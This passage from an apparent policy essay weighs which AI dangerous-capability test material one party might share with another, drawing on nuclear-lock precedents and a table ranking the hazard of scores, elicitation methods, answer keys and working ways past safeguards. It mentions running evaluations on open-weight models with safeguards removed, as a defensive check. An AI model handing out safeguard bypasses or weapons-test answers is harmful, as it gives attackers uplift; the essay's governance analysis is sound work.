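A sceptic might also cite the nuclear locks that the United States described to the Soviet Union, since the two countries were then much more hostile than Washington and Beijing are now. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied why such sharing happens in some cases and not in others. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, compares four:

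| Country | Period | Safety and security technology | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic | Shared it |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | Withheld it |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld it |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared it |

Ding's explanation is that an official can explain a basic device in a speech, but a complex one also requires know-how that nobody has written down. Engineers have to work together to pass that on, and they can easily stray into discussing how the weapons themselves work. They need enough trust and experience with each other to know where to stop. American and Russian scientists built this up through years of cooperation. Contacts between American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended in 1999 amid accusations of Chinese spying.

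Four cases are too few to separate this explanation from politics, and Russia in the 1990s was also unusually friendly and short of money. But the distinction between basic and complex technology applies well to AI tests. A can write down a report format or a pass mark in full, as with the basic lock. Elicitation is more like the complex device, because good testers learn much of it by practice, and A's testers could hardly teach it to B's without discussing what A's models can do.

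RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similarly cautious lesson from the locks, suggesting that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss risk-management protocols or incident reporting. It also argues that experts who meet now will find it easier to cooperate later, which is a reason to start with less sensitive subjects.

The locks are a weaker precedent for sharing test material than they first appear. They make a bomb harder to set off without permission, so the Americans had little to fear if a third party learned how they worked. Leaking the answer key to a weapons test is more dangerous because it could help a third party build a weapon.

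### Why the danger of a document can grow

Disclosure is also irreversible. If A withholds its questions this year, it can still release them next year, but once it releases them it can't take them back. When A is unsure, this favours waiting if the delay would do little harm. That is usually true of an answer key, but a year's delay could defeat the purpose of a warning about a dangerous model.

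AI models keep improving, which may make an old document more useful. A terrorist group might steal ten questions from a weapons test and need the right answer to all of them. A model that answers each correctly 48% of the time, the score Claude Opus 4.5 got on the virology test, has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of getting all ten right. At 90%, the chance is 35%. The calculation treats the questions as independent, which they probably aren't, but the increase would be large either way. Safeguards on a closed model might stop the group, but open-weight models have been only months behind the best closed ones, at least in cyber skills.

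Capable, freely available models partly reverse the usual ranking of test material, in which answers are more sensitive than questions. When models were weak, answers were scarce and the questions taught a beginner little. Once a freely available model can answer most of the questions, an attacker's main difficulty is knowing what to ask, and an expert's question set provides that knowledge. A good plan also becomes more sensitive, because a model that can carry out individual steps is more useful to someone who already has the steps in order.

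Physical obstacles limit this effect. Ho and Berg describe sceptics who stress hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which a better model can't provide directly. Success rates were low in both groups of the Massachusetts trial, which supports the sceptics' view, at least for novices using 2025 models.

### A judgement for each kind of information

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* has researchers rate both the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales. The two ratings place a project in one of four groups, from no risk to critical risk. For projects in the middle of that range, researchers might go ahead but leave methods or data out of the published version. NSABB's split vote suggests that experts would sometimes rate the same document differently, but their ratings would at least show whether they disagreed about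 probability or impact.

The table applies the same idea more loosely to what A might send B. Its verdicts are judgements, and a government with secret evidence might reach different ones.

| Information | Is the hazard overstated? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of released models | Mostly yes | B can often read or measure them already |
| Score range, human baseline and pass mark | Yes | They contain no weapons knowledge, and leaving them out costs trust |
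| Number of questions on each topic | Somewhat | Public lists reveal many priorities, but not the gaps in A's defences |
| Scores of unreleased models | Yes for terrorism, no for competition | A score teaches nobody to build a weapon, but B can't get it elsewhere |
| New elicitation methods | No | They may improve B's models too |
| Working ways past safeguards | No, until A has fixed them | A reader can use them at once |
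| Difficult questions without answers | Less each year | Better models can supply the answers |
| Answer keys and unfiltered transcripts | No | They save an attacker time, and A can't recall them |

A can check the row on unanswered questions itself by running its question set on the best open-weight model every few months, on its own computers and with the safeguards removed. If the score rises from 30% to 80%, A should start guarding the questions almost as carefully as the answers, including any old sets it had thought safe to share.
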